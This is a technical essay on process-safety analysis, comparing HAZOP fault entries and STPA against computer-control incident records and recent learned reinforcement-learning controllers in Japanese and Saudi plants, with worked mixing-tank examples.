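Coarse states lose information too. Suppose the feed to the tank rises by 2 m³ an hour. If the valve drifts open enough to pass an extra 1 m³ an hour, the level rises. If it passes an extra 3 m³ an hour, the level falls. A graph that calls all these changes "moderate" has one effect raising the level and one lowering it in both cases, so it cannot show whether the level rises or falls.

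One fault can also hide another. If the tank's valve has stuck half open, a transmitter that fails high cannot empty the tank. *The Fail-Safe Feature of the Lapp & Powers Fault Tree* (Locks, 1980) covers safe failures more broadly by separating "good", "failed safe" and "failed unsafe" states. An exclusive OR gate, which requires one cause without the other, could remove harmless combinations from a tree. Hunt left these gates out as a needless complication, and Ju and colleagues treated two simultaneous complete or stuck failures as negligibly rare. If two independent faults are each present 0.1% of the time, they should coincide one millionth of the time. But Andow and colleagues warned that a common cause can reduce safety by orders of magnitude. A controller that sets several outputs by one rule is an obvious candidate for a common cause.

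Finally, the signs in the models must be fixed. Ju and colleagues excluded reversed parts because inspection before start-up can almost always find them. This is reasonable for a controller set to the wrong action or a valve assembled the wrong way round, since either would be reversed under all conditions. A learned controller whose response changes sign between operating regions could pass that inspection, and an analyst would need to know where the signs change to draw its graph.

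## Incident reviews: computer control and failures outside the three entries

Long before any plant used a learned controller, ordinary control software was causing accidents that the three entries describe poorly. In some of these accidents, every component worked as built, and the mistake was in what people had designed or programmed the equipment to do.

### Thirty-four incidents

In 1981 HSE issued a booklet on microprocessors in industry, and Jones, in *Computers in Chemical Plant*, later used HSE's incident studies to argue for more awareness of the risks. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) is the second edition of a 1995 booklet on why control systems go wrong, based on 34 incidents. HSE left the analysis unchanged because it judged that the lessons still applied. Brazendale (1995), in *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector*, gave the percentage of incidents whose primary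 cause arose in each phase of work. The counts here are calculated from those percentages.

| Phase | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 15 | 44.1% |
| Changes after commissioning | 7 | 20.6% |
| Design and implementation | 5 | 14.7% |
| Operation and maintenance | 5 | 14.7% |
| Installation and commissioning | 2 | 5.9% |

Specification, design and installation together account for 22 of the 34, so nearly two-thirds of the causes were in place before the plant began operating. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, a trade report on the booklet, puts this share at about three-fifths.

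When a HAZOP team writes that a loop fails, it normally means that the loop has stopped doing what the designers specified. In the largest group of incidents (44%), the specification itself was inadequate. Brazendale, who worked for HSE, wrote that sometimes nobody had analysed the plant's hazards thoroughly enough, and sometimes nobody had assessed what a critical failure of the control system would mean for the specification. The table classifies incidents by when people made the mistake and doesn't show what the valve did. Incidents of the second kind could easily involve an output that went high or low, so 44% is not the share of incidents that the three entries would miss.

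Brazendale also warned that the sample was too small to be statistically significant. Even in a random sample, 15 out of 34 would be consistent with a true share from about 29% to 61%. HSE also had a reason to choose instructive cases over typical ones, because it wanted to show that people could have prevented obvious defects.

In one incident, a gas valve on a reactor opened without a command from the program or an operator. The waste gas vent line ruptured and released noxious gas. Investigators found nothing wrong with the valve and traced the fault to the electronic card that drove it. Several cards shared the same wires, and each should have acted only on messages carrying its own address. This card lacked an earth connection, so its address was not unique and it acted on messages meant for another card. The fault went unnoticed for six years after commissioning, until a particular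 combination of plant states revealed it.

The valve had to freeze if its air supply failed, so the designers had used a type of card that sends pulses. That type had a spare input that needed earthing, and this was the missing connection. A worksheet row reading "gas valve fails open" would have described the effect. But teams usually treat such a failure as random, and this one depended on the commands the computer was sending to other equipment.

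### Malfunctions that leave the system running

The French Ministry of Ecology, Sustainable Development and Energy's *Accident Analysis of Industrial Automation* draws on a larger collection of 325 accidents. The ministry searched ARIA, its accident database, for cases up to the end of 2012 that involved the "processing function", meaning the computers, wiring, programs, displays and control room staff that link sensors to valves. In 50 of the accidents, the plant lacked automation that might have prevented or limited the accident. The other 275 involved a failure in the processing function itself, which the ministry divided into 173 monitoring errors by operators and 102 component failures, a category that includes software.

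In more than half of the 102 component failures, the system malfunctioned without failing completely. The ministry attributes this to the system's dependence on programming. Programming flaws made up 20% of the root causes the ministry identified across the 275 accidents.

Some programming mistakes had effects that a HAZOP team would recognise. In 2009 a chemical plant changed its control system, but nobody carried over the recommended flow of salt water to a gas scrubber. The flow stayed at its minimum, which was too low for the plant's production at the time, and 2.5 kg of ammonia escaped. The controller was following its program, but the effect on the scrubber was the same as if the flow loop had failed low.

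Other mistakes are harder to place in a worksheet. At a glue factory in 2004, the control system closed valves on a caustic soda line as intended, but so fast that it caused water hammer, a pressure surge in suddenly stopped liquid, and 50 litres leaked. At a chemical plant in 2002, a faulty flowmeter misreported the flow of nitric acid into a reactor. Because of a programming error, bypassing the low-level alarm also bypassed the high-level alarm. A valve opened when it should have stayed closed, the reactor overheated, and nitrogen oxides escaped. A HAZOP row for that flow could have recorded the right direction of deviation but wrongly listed the high-level alarm as a safeguard.

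Correct programming doesn't help if the designers chose the wrong measurement. *Control*, a chapter of the casebook *What Went Wrong?*, describes a low-pressure alarm on a firefighting water supply. Someone isolated the supply by mistake, and the pressure trapped in the pipe kept the alarm silent, much as a blocked impulse line keeps a reading constant. The alarm could detect low pressure, as specified, but the designers had wanted to know whether water was available.

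More than half of the French accidents happened outside normal operation, for example during maintenance or a restart. *Hazards Inherent to Control Systems* (2016), a conference paper on control system case studies, warns that a system that gives the best product from typical feed may behave poorly in abnormal conditions. Early HAZOP teams concentrated on the steady state, so they would have been least likely to examine these conditions.

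Neither HSE's collection nor the French one can show how often such accidents happen. The average number of accidents per year in the French review tripled from 1992–2001 to 2002–2012. The ministry suggests that the spread of automation might explain the increase. If the number of automated systems also tripled, each system was no more likely to cause an accident than before. The ministry warns that ARIA records events and is not designed to measure reliability, and that reporting varies between industries. An output that froze but did no harm would probably not appear in ARIA.

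The split between human and equipment errors is uncertain too. The ministry attributes half of the monitoring errors to problems of perception, and in nearly 80% of those the operator lacked information needed to understand the situation. These cases make up about two in five monitoring errors, and another reviewer might have counted many of them as design faults.

### Too many failure modes to list

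Brazendale wrote that the failure modes of computer-based systems are "complex, very large in number, and not always predictable". A computer might fail to carry out a critical task, or it might do something else, such as opening a valve at the wrong time. Brazendale concluded that nobody can test such a system fully. For example, a program with 30 on/off inputs has 2³⁰ (about a billion) possible combinations. Testing one combination a second would take 34 years, even without trying them in different orders.

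The paper describes IEC 1508, a draft international standard that later became IEC 61508. The draft distinguishes type A components, which have predictable failure modes and good failure data, from type B components, such as microprocessors, which do not. A spring-opposed valve that loses its air seems a clear example of a predictable failure, and the high and low entries suit it well. The three entries can still describe where a microprocessor's output ends up, but they do not list the ways the device can fail.

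The draft also required designers to assume that a control system would call on the plant's protection system at least once in ten years, unless the control system met the standard. This rate matches the 0.1 dangerous failures a year in Beedle's LOPA example. But it is a limit on what designers may claim, not a measurement, so it cannot show how often software errors or other faults cause a loop to fail.

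### Frozen as a design choice

As Smith recommended in 1970, digital control systems often deliberately freeze a loop's output when one of the loop's components fails. Many plants now use distributed control systems, in which networked computers run the loops. *Safety Enhancement for Basic Process Control Using 4-20 mA Signal Transmission* (Muangmool, 2021) explains how these systems respond to a bad signal. In fully digital networks, each measurement can carry a status of good, uncertain or bad. With 4 to 20 mA wiring, the control system has to recognise a fault from an out-of-range current, such as those NE 43 defines. The system then usually switches the loop to manual automatically and holds the controller's output at its last good value.

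On the 20 m³ tank, this moves a dead transmitter from the "output low" row of the worksheet to the "output frozen" row. If a broken wire cuts off the level signal, a simple controller closes the outlet valve and the tank overflows. A system that detects the fault leaves the valve half open, so the level changes only if the feed does. The operator then has more time to respond, but has to do so without a level display.

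The held value can be harmful. Suppose a deteriorating connection lowers the tank's signal from 12 mA to 4 mA over a minute, before the current drops to 3.6 mA and the system detects the fault. Until then the system accepts the reading, which falls from 50% to 0%. A controller with a gain of 1 lowers its output by the same 50 points, to zero. The system then holds the output there, with the valve shut, and the tank overflows as it does in the "output low" row.

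Designers can choose other responses to a fault. Muangmool's thesis describes a conflict between keeping the plant running, which favours holding the output, and safety, which may require the loop to shut the process down. Muangmool designed eight control schemes that add such fault responses to ordinary loops, with rules for recovery after the fault clears, and showed in simulation that they worked. Closing the fuel valve is usually safe for a furnace, but the tank's outlet valve has no obvious safe position.

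A HAZOP team needs to know how the engineers configured the loop. If a transmitter sticks at a plausible 12 mA, the system can't detect the fault from the current alone, and the controller keeps responding to the signal.

A system can also reject a signal it should have acted on. At a French cosmetics plant in 2012, dimethyl ether leaked from a transfer hose. The gas detectors quickly saturated and sent an off-scale signal, which should have triggered the safety response. According to the ministry, defective electronic cards caused the system to treat the signal as a detector fault and take no action. The operator noticed the leak and alerted the truck driver, who closed the valve on the tank. The manufacturer of the cards had identified the problem in 2008, but not all the cards at this plant had been updated.

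In other plants, a dead sensor still has the effect Isaac described in 1960. In 2006 a pressure sensor at a French chemical plant wrongly read high, and the control system closed the valve supplying heat to a distillation column. Technicians then disconnected the sensor for maintenance. Nobody had programmed the system to work without it, and the loss of signal opened the valve. The temperature rose from 24 to 120 °C in half an hour, and sulphur dichloride leaked out. This accident fits the old entries well, since one sensor caused the valve to close and then to open.

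### Software that does what its developers intended

Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, goes further than Brazendale and argues that software does not "fail" unless the hardware running it does. Computer programs don't wear out or stop at random. They usually cause losses by doing what their developers intended, in a plant where that behaviour is unsafe. Leveson traces most of these losses to errors in the requirements. The developers either made wrong or incomplete assumptions about the plant or what the software needed to do, or left some plant states and conditions unhandled.

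This is too strong as a rule for all software. The ministry's list of programming errors includes programs that activate the wrong component or do the opposite of what the plant requested, which no developer intended. Brazendale calls mistakes in specification and design "systematic faults" and counts them as causes of failure. The disagreement is partly about words, but the wording matters in a HAZOP because a row that begins "level loop fails" doesn't prompt anyone to ask what the loop might do when it is working.

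Leveson's main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. During a restart, operators were warming a reactor with ethylbenzene, which reacted unexpectedly with the catalyst and produced gas. The liquid in a separation vessel rose too high, and an automatic system closed the outlet to the flare to keep the liquid out, but this also trapped the gas. The pressure rose faster than the relief devices could handle, and the reactor exploded.

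The protection system had worked as designed. Engineers had configured the process control system for normal operation, so it gave the operators little help with the restart and did not stop the process when temperature and pressure became unsafe.

A HAZOP team could have identified the closed gas outlet by considering the deviation "no flow", whatever had closed it. The chemical reaction was harder to foresee. Everyone believed that ethylbenzene would not react with the catalyst, but the catalyst's composition had changed since the original tests. Knowing more about how the controller could fail would not have corrected that belief.

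Leveson writes only one sentence about AI in process control. Operators now mostly supervise automation, which requires harder judgements and more training than following a procedure, and she writes that introducing AI "will exacerbate all of these problems". She gives no example, and the sentence is more about operators' work than about how a controller's outputs might go wrong.

### Comparing HAZOP with STPA

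Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) partly to find accidents in which nothing has failed. An STPA team defines the losses and hazards, then draws the controllers, human and automatic, with the commands they give and the feedback they receive. The team then looks for commands that would be unsafe and works out how each could arise. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists four ways a command can be unsafe. The following examples apply them to the command that opens the tank's outlet valve wider.

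| How the command is unsafe | Example | Nearest HAZOP entry |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | Feed rises, but the valve stays half open or closes | Frozen or low |
| Given when it causes a hazard | Valve opens fully when the tank is nearly empty | High |
| Too early, too late or out of order | Valve opens only after the tank has begun to overflow | None |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Valve opens for a surge in the feed and stays open afterwards | High or frozen |

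The three entries cover much of this table, but they describe only where the valve is. They do not prompt a team to ask whether that position suits the conditions or whether the valve reached it in time.

According to Leveson, very few scientific comparisons of HAZOP and STPA exist. Many of the published ones use simple systems, and they often compare an inexperienced STPA team with an expert HAZOP team. Leveson considers a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues the most useful. It examined the carbon dioxide removal system of a real fertiliser plant. An experienced HAZOP team had studied the system before the plant started up and generated 436 actions. The design did not require a seal gas supply to be cut off when the methanator, a reactor that turns leftover carbon oxides into methane, tripped. The HAZOP had not identified this requirement, and its absence contributed to a later hydrogen fire.

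An STPA team then analysed the same system without knowing about the fire, using only information available before start-up. The team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, knew the system less well and had less than half the time. Both methods found physical problems such as a blocked or failed valve. Only the STPA team anticipated the causes of the fire and the corrections the plant later made. The researchers concluded that the HAZOP had not adequately considered missing or unsafe logic, missing feedback and conflicts between controllers, among other weaknesses.

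This is good evidence that STPA can find a serious design error that a competent HAZOP missed, but much weaker evidence that STPA is better overall. The comparison centres on an accident that the HAZOP was already known to have missed, so STPA could only equal or beat it there. Leveson gives no total for the STPA team's recommendations and doesn't report whether the HAZOP found any hazards that the STPA team missed. A fairer test would use several plants chosen before anyone knew what had gone wrong in them. Leveson writes that comparisons in the process industry are only beginning and more are needed, including comparisons of cost.

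### Extending HAZOP

HAZOP practitioners had considered computers. *Computer Control and Human Error* (1995) includes a chapter on applying HAZOP to computer-controlled plants and presents a method for control-system HAZOP (CHAZOP) based on an analysis of incidents. The IChemE guide's chapter on computer-controlled processes, called *Advanced Aspects of HAZOP Study* in the third edition, describes two levels of examination. An enhanced HAZOP is an ordinary study with more attention to the computer, while a CHAZOP examines the whole computer system, including hardware and software.

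Leveson judges that attempts to extend the traditional methods to software have not succeeded in practice, but she cites no study for this. The fertiliser plant comparison doesn't settle the question, because she does not mention a CHAZOP there. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022), which adapts HAZOP to systems with learned components, describes HAZOP as easier to conduct than STPA and clearer to communicate.

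One argument for leaving the software out of an ordinary HAZOP is that a team can work out the effect of a valve's position without knowing which line of code was wrong, as with Lawley's "LCV fails open". This is true of several of the accidents described here, including the gas release caused by the misaddressed card. In 2005 a poorly calibrated sensor at a French chemical plant caused a control valve to close, and 0.6 tonnes of hydrogen chloride escaped from the furnaces and vents in ten minutes. A HAZOP entry for that valve closing would have covered the effect without mentioning the sensor.

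The same reasoning does not extend to safeguards, because the linked alarm bypass and the rejected gas detector signal both disabled protection that a worksheet might have relied on. Neither would appear in a list of valve positions, so someone has to examine the control system itself to find them.

It also works less well when a valve's correct position depends on what the rest of the plant is doing. The fertiliser plant needed to supply seal gas in normal operation and cut it off when the methanator tripped. A team considering "valve stuck open" might have foreseen the fire, but only if it had considered that entry together with the trip. A team could search for such gaps by asking where every valve should be after every trip, which would take 500 questions for 50 valves and 10 trips. Engineers can check the answers for a conventional control system against its written logic, but a learned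 controller may have no such logic.

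## Trials and simulations: learned controllers against the old assumptions

A worksheet row such as "level loop fails, output high" depends on six assumptions about simple hardware:

- One measurement drives one output.
- The direction of a fault follows from the hardware.
- A fault is a break that begins at some moment.
- A controller is either working or failed.
- The plant's other loops hold still or act normally.
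- The controller behaves the same way until someone changes it.

This list is inferred from how teams use the three entries, and no known early guide states it. Most of these assumptions had already failed in ordinary plants before anyone trained a controller. The fairest comparison for a learned controller is model predictive control, which also moves several valves by one rule, but engineers can read that rule.

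### Two loops on a mixing tank

A mixing tank receives 50 L/min of water at 80 °C and 50 L/min at 20 °C, so it delivers 100 L/min at 50 °C. Each inlet valve passes 100 L/min when fully open. A temperature loop moves the hot valve, and a flow loop moves the cold valve to keep the total at 100 L/min. If *H* is the hot flow and *C* the cold flow,

temperature = (80H + 20C) / (H + C)

Suppose the temperature loop fails with its output high and the hot valve opens fully. If the cold flow stayed at 50 L/min, the tank would deliver 150 L/min at 60 °C. But the flow loop is still working, so it closes the cold valve to bring the total back to 100 L/min. This raises the tank's outlet temperature to 80 °C and increases the error from 10 °C to 30 °C, even though the flow loop is working correctly.

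A smaller fault is harder to see. If the temperature reading is 6 °C too low, the temperature loop adds hot water until the display shows 50 °C, but the water is actually at 56 °C. Meanwhile, the flow loop cuts the cold water to keep the total flow normal. The flows settle at 60 L/min hot and 40 L/min cold, with neither valve near a limit. Without the flow loop, the hot flow would have had to rise to 75 L/min, and the operators could have noticed that the total was 125 L/min.

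Ordinary loops do all of this. The question for a learned controller is what it adds.

### Learned controllers in service

The trial at JSR's plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, is the best documented. Yokogawa had first tested the algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), on a training rig of three water tanks in 2019 and on a simulated vinyl acetate plant in 2020. For JSR's distillation column, the engineers built a simulator from the plant's design information and used it to train the algorithm, which learned a control rule. They checked the rule against past operating data, including data from times when problems had occurred, and then against live data.

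Yokogawa's undated customer story *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that operators at this stage typed the proposed valve settings into the control system. The controller then moved two valves directly for 840 hours. The plant kept its interlocks, and the companies had planned what to do if the AI malfunctioned.

The Japanese refiner ENEOS uses larger systems, developed with the AI company Preferred Networks, at its Kawasaki refinery. Preferred Networks reports that in a two-day trial on a butadiene extraction unit, the system monitored 25 operating factors and adjusted 12 valves. The version in continuous operation monitors 13 factors and adjusts nine valves, according to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation of AI-Based Autonomous Petrochemical Plant System* (2023). Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin World's First AI-Based Autonomous Operation* (2024)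 describes a second, later system on a crude oil distillation unit. ENEOS's undated web page *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists both systems as in regular operation.

Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia uses several coordinated FKDPP controllers, or agents, to remove acid gases. Engineers trained them on a simulator, then introduced them in three phases, according to Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025).

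| Unit | Start | Sensors | Valves | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butadiene distillation, Yokkaichi | January 2022 | Not given | 2 | 40% less steam than under manual control |
| Butadiene extraction, Kawasaki | January 2023 | 363 | 9 | More economical and efficient than manual operation |
| Crude oil distillation, Kawasaki | January 2024 | 930 | 13 | More stable and efficient than manual operation |
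| Acid gas removal, Fadhili | Announced October 2025 | Not given | Not given | 10–15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power |

Yokogawa has since turned the method into a commercial product. Its *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announced that the CENTUM plant control system would include AI functions as standard from 19 November 2026. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a machine-written news summary, adds that an "AI control block" now runs in the same field controller as the ordinary loops, and that operators follow it on their usual screens.

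These results come from the companies that built or run the systems, and they mostly concern energy, quality and stability. The disturbances they describe are ones the plants could expect: rain, snow and changes in outdoor temperature at Yokkaichi, and changes of crude oil and throughput at Kawasaki. Yokogawa's accounts of Yokkaichi describe no test in which someone fed the controller a false reading or jammed a valve. The check against past data would have covered such faults only if the plant's records contained them.

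The running time is short for judging rare failures. If failures arrive at random and none occurs in *t* years, the true rate is below about 3/*t* a year with 95% confidence. Thirty-five days without a dangerous failure would show only that the rate was below 31 a year, and a full year without one would lower that limit to three. Supporting the rate of 0.1 a year in Beedle's LOPA example would take 30 failure-free years. By December 2026 the four units had at most about 13 years of service combined, and adding their service together treats different controllers on different processes as if they were the same.

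### One measurement, one output

In the mixing tank, an extra litre a minute of hot water raises the temperature by 0.3 °C if the cold flow is fixed. With the flow loop in automatic, the cold flow falls by a litre a minute and the temperature rises by 0.6 °C. The temperature controller has only one output, but its effect on the tank also depends on the cold-water valve, which the flow loop moves.

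A model predictive controller handles the same interaction by calculation. Suppose the temperature is e_T °C below its set point and the total flow is e_F L/min below its own. Near the normal operating point, the moves that correct both errors are

change in hot flow = e_T / 0.6 + e_F / 2

change in cold flow = −e_T / 0.6 + e_F / 2

A low temperature reading opens the hot valve and closes the cold one, while a low flow reading opens both. If the temperature transmitter fails and the system accepts a reading at the bottom of its range, the tank delivers 100 L/min at 80 °C. If the flow transmitter fails instead, both valves open fully and the tank delivers 200 L/min at 50 °C.

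With two separate loops, the valves end in exactly the same positions. When the flow transmitter fails, the flow loop opens the cold valve fully, and the temperature loop then has to open the hot valve fully to keep the water at 50 °C. Interacting loops therefore broke the assumption before model predictive control, which only made the interaction explicit in its model.

The newer systems have many more inputs that can fail. If all 930 sensors on the Kawasaki crude unit feed the controller, and each can read high, low or frozen, there are 2,790 single faults to consider. At five minutes a row, a HAZOP team would need about 232 hours. If 1% of the sensors were faulty at any time, as Skala suggested for process instruments in general, about nine would be wrong, and the controller would almost never receive a full set of correct readings. Whether this helps or harms may depend on how the controller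 was trained. A rule fitted to plant records may have learned to tolerate common sensor faults because the records contain them, but a rule trained on a simulator with perfect sensors was never exposed to them.

Some of the readings may also come from learned models. According to Le Fil IA, the new CENTUM release can estimate a concentration or a product quality from temperatures, pressures and flows. If a controller used both a temperature and an estimate based on it, one bad thermometer would corrupt both inputs, and the two wrong values could be consistent with each other.

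### The direction of a fault

The sign rule gives the direction of a fault from the transmitter, the controller action and the valve. Configurable fault responses had already made the rule less reliable, since a technician can set a transmitter to send either a high or a low signal when it fails. Model predictive control makes it less reliable still, because the controller's response to a reading can depend on which limits the plant has reached.

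Suppose the hot water supply cannot exceed 60 L/min and the temperature set point is 56 °C, so the tank runs at 60 L/min hot and 40 L/min cold. If the flow reading then falls by 10 L/min, the controller would normally open both valves, but here only the cold one can open further. Opening it by 10 L/min would correct the flow reading but cool the tank to about 53 °C. The controller's response depends on how heavily its engineers weighted temperature against flow. An engineer can still work out that response, because the model, the limits and the weights are all written down.

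With a learned rule there may be nothing to work it out from. Suppose engineers train a controller for the hot valve on temperature readings between 40 and 60 °C, and leave the ordinary flow loop on the cold valve. Within that range, the controller's rule is very close to

hot flow = 50 + 2.5 × (50 − reading)

At 45 °C, for example, it calls for 62.5 L/min. Its response to lower readings depends on the mathematical form of the rule and on chance details of the training, because the training data do not determine it. If the transmitter fails and reads 0 °C, four rules that agree to within 2 L/min over the whole training range could respond as follows.

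| Behaviour of the rule below 40 °C | Hot flow | Tank temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Continues in a straight line | 100 L/min, the valve's limit | 80 °C |
| Keeps the value it had at 40 °C | 75 L/min | 65 °C |
| Returns to its average output | 50 L/min | 50 °C |
| Follows a slight curve, by subtracting 0.002 × (50 − reading)³ | 0 L/min | 20 °C |

The first rule does what an ordinary temperature loop would do, while the last moves the valve to the opposite end of its travel. If the false reading fell gradually rather than suddenly, the last rule would first open the valve, heating the tank to about 70 °C, and then begin to close it once the reading fell below 30 °C. A test of the controller's action at normal temperatures would not have revealed this, because the rule responds in the correct direction there.

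The example is invented. Real controllers have more inputs, which makes the problem worse, because each reading can be within its usual range while the combination is new. Testing every combination of just two values for each of the 24 operating factors on the Kawasaki crude unit would take nearly 17 million runs.

The effect of a frozen reading also depends on hidden design choices. In an ordinary loop, the integral term usually drives the output to its limit. The learned rule above has no integral term, so a reading frozen at 52 °C would give a steady 45 L/min of hot water, and the tank would settle at 47 °C. If the engineers had instead trained the controller to choose the *change* in valve position at each step, a frozen reading would produce the same change every step until the valve reached its limit. The same transmitter fault therefore belongs in the worksheet as "output frozen" for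 the first controller and "output low" for the second.

Learned controllers break this assumption in a new way. An engineer can derive how an ordinary loop or a model predictive controller will respond to a reading nobody has seen before, but someone has to run a learned controller to find out. Yokogawa defines its autonomous control AI as robust enough to handle unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent", but a HAZOP team would need to know what that extent is.

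Designers can restore some of the lost knowledge by choosing a form of rule that can only open the hot valve as the reading falls, which rules out the curved case. They can also have the control system reject any reading outside the training range and hold the valve, which turns the fault into the familiar "output frozen". Single-sensor faults are practical to test in a simulator. The 2,790 faults that would take a team weeks to discuss require a modest number of runs, though engineers would have to repeat them for each operating condition that matters. None of these measures catches the thermometer that reads 6 °C low, because its reading of 50 °C is the most common one in the data.

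### Faults with a beginning

Maintenance records make it seem that a fault starts on a particular day. That idea never described gradual drift well, and it doesn't apply at all to software that does what its developers specified. The card in HSE's collection was misaddressed for years before anyone noticed.

Like that card, a gap in training data can stay hidden until conditions expose it. The Yokkaichi trial ran from 17 January to 21 February, so a rule unsuitable for hot weather could have run for all 35 days without trouble. The defect would have been present from the start but appeared only in July. The longer field test tested for this, since outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C over the year, and Yokogawa reported stable control and no problems. It could not rule out defects that appear only in conditions that did not occur that year.

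For LOPA, analysts then need to know how often the plant enters a condition that the training missed, which depends as much on how the plant is run as on the controller. Suppose a refinery changes crude oil twice a month and one change in a hundred takes the unit outside the training data. That happens 0.24 times a year, more than twice the 0.1 a year that analysts commonly assume for the whole loop. If only a tenth of those occasions are dangerous, the contribution falls to 0.024 a year. Both fractions are guesses, and the equipment failure rates that analysts normally consult would not help them find better ones.

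*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) was an early attempt to look for such faults. Its method divides a study into three levels: the whole system, the development of the learned component, and the component's internal layers. At the second level, analysts study steps such as data collection, labelling and deployment instead of the pipes and vessels of an ordinary HAZOP. The guide words change meaning to match, so LESS means too little data and PART OF means an incomplete structure, definition or setting. The method calls a fault at this level a latent hazard because it can cause harm only through the rest of the system.

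Applied to the mixing tank, "less data" would lead a team to notice that the training contained no readings below 40 °C, but they would still have to find out what the rule does there. The paper's own example is an underwater vehicle that uses a camera to find its dock. It covers only object recognition and leaves out the reinforcement learning that plans the vehicle's motion, so it is closer to a study of a learned transmitter than of a learned controller. The paper also describes conventional methods, including CHAZOP, as obsolete for learned systems. That seems too strong, because the top level of its own analysis largely follows HAZOP and lists "no data from sensor" among the causes.

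### Working or failed

Engineers had stopped dividing controllers strictly into working and failed well before learned controllers arrived. Arner and Angstadt's database listed partial failures, and Anyakora counted faults in controller settings separately from faults in controllers. Learned controllers add more cases between working and failed, as a change in the tank's hot supply can show.

Suppose the hot water cools from 80 to 60 °C. An ordinary temperature loop keeps adding hot water until the reading returns to 50 °C, which takes 75 L/min hot and 25 cold. A model predictive controller usually reaches 50 °C too, even if its model is still set to 80 °C, because it corrects for the difference between its predictions and the readings. The straight-line learned rule settles at 62.5 L/min hot and 37.5 cold, which leaves the tank at 45 °C even though all the equipment is healthy and the rule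 is running exactly as trained.

The missing integral term causes this, and an old controller without one would do the same. Engineers can give a learned controller the accumulated error as an input. But the example shows why "failed" is hard to define for a rule that nobody wrote to a specification. At Yokkaichi, the controller keeps the column's level within 5% of its target, and the staff told Yokogawa that they would like to reach about 2%. A level 6% from the target would be poor performance, but whether it was a failure would depend on what else was happening in the column.

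The training score is the nearest thing that many learned controllers have to a specification. In Yokogawa's announcement of the year-long test, Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, which developed FKDPP with the company, called the design of this score the key to reinforcement learning. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, used a common form of it for a simulated formaldehyde plant:

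score = −Σ |yᵢ − set pointᵢ|

where the yᵢ are the process variables. The best possible score is zero, with every variable at its set point. If engineers trained the mixing tank's controller by this formula on the plant's own readings, the state with 60 L/min hot and 40 cold would earn a perfect score, because the faulty thermometer shows 50 °C. On a simulator they could score the true temperature instead and include false readings in the training. Without such steps, a controller can score well throughout its training and give no indication of what it does with a bad sensor.

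### What the other loops do

A HAZOP team that considers one failure usually assumes that the rest of the plant either stays as it was or responds as designed. In the mixing tank, with the hot valve fully open, the water reaches 60 °C if the cold valve doesn't move and 80 °C if its loop responds as designed. If the tank's lining could withstand no more than 70 °C, the team would record a hazard only under the second assumption.

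The effect of a jammed valve also depends on how the engineers paired the loops. Suppose the temperature loop moves the cold valve and the flow loop moves the hot one. If the hot valve jams fully open, the temperature loop opens the cold valve fully as well, and the tank delivers 200 L/min at 50 °C, which is double the normal flow. With the other pairing, the same jam causes overheating. Ordinary loops therefore break this assumption too, but a team can see the pairing on the piping drawing, so HAZOP can handle the problem if someone thinks to ask.

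If a model predictive controller runs both valves, it cannot satisfy both set points after the jam, and the cold valve may settle anywhere between shut and fully open, depending on the controller's weights. A learned controller would also compromise between the set points, but its training would determine how. If no training run included a jammed valve, the tank is in a condition that the training did not cover, even though every reading is correct.

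The same question arises when several learned controllers work together, as they do at Fadhili. If one agent receives a bad reading, its moves change the conditions for the others, which may then be operating outside the range of their training even though they have no fault. Model predictive controllers on neighbouring units can disturb each other in the same way, but engineers can calculate their responses in advance. Gas Processing News reports that the Fadhili agents connect to the plant's existing control system so that its safety functions still apply, but it does not report how the remaining agents respond if one of them stops.

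### Behaviour that stays fixed

The sixth assumption can fail without reinforcement learning. People change ordinary controllers, as HSE's incidents showed, and controllers that retune themselves existed long before reinforcement learning reached chemical plants. Learning still seems to break this assumption more obviously than the others, because a controller that kept learning while it ran the plant could behave differently in March from how it behaved when the HAZOP team met in January.

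The Yokkaichi controller seems to have changed in the usual way, through new versions, although the published accounts differ. The plant shut down for maintenance after the 35-day trial. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa stressed that the same control model could remain in use even after modifications to the plant. In its customer story, however, Yokogawa reports that a new version "with even higher stability" began operating after the shutdown, in April 2022. Both accounts could be true if the old version would still have worked and the engineers improved it anyway.

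When an engineer changes the gain of an ordinary controller from 1 to 2, the valve moves further but in the same direction, so the existing HAZOP worksheet rows still apply. Retraining a learned controller can change its response everywhere at once, including in regions nobody meant to alter. In the four-rule example, a retrained controller could move from the first row of the table to the last while its normal performance changed by no more than 2 L/min. A plant would need to repeat its fault tests for each version and record which version they covered.

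A fixed rule can also become wrong when heat exchangers foul, feeds change, or staff work around unreliable equipment, as they did on Crawley's offshore platform. Model predictive control has the same weakness. Yokogawa says conventional advanced control responds poorly to major changes in feed composition or machinery. Yokogawa was promoting an alternative at the time, but the limitation is real, because a model fitted to old plant data predicts how the plant used to respond.

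### When the learned rule only adjusts set points

Many engineers would answer that most of this is irrelevant, because a learned controller need not move a valve. Yokogawa distinguishes AI that moves valves directly from AI that enters set points for existing loops and AI that suggests set points to operators. In the last two cases, an ordinary controller still moves each valve. Its transmitter can still fail and its valve can still jam, so the HAZOP rows for high, low and frozen output remain correct.

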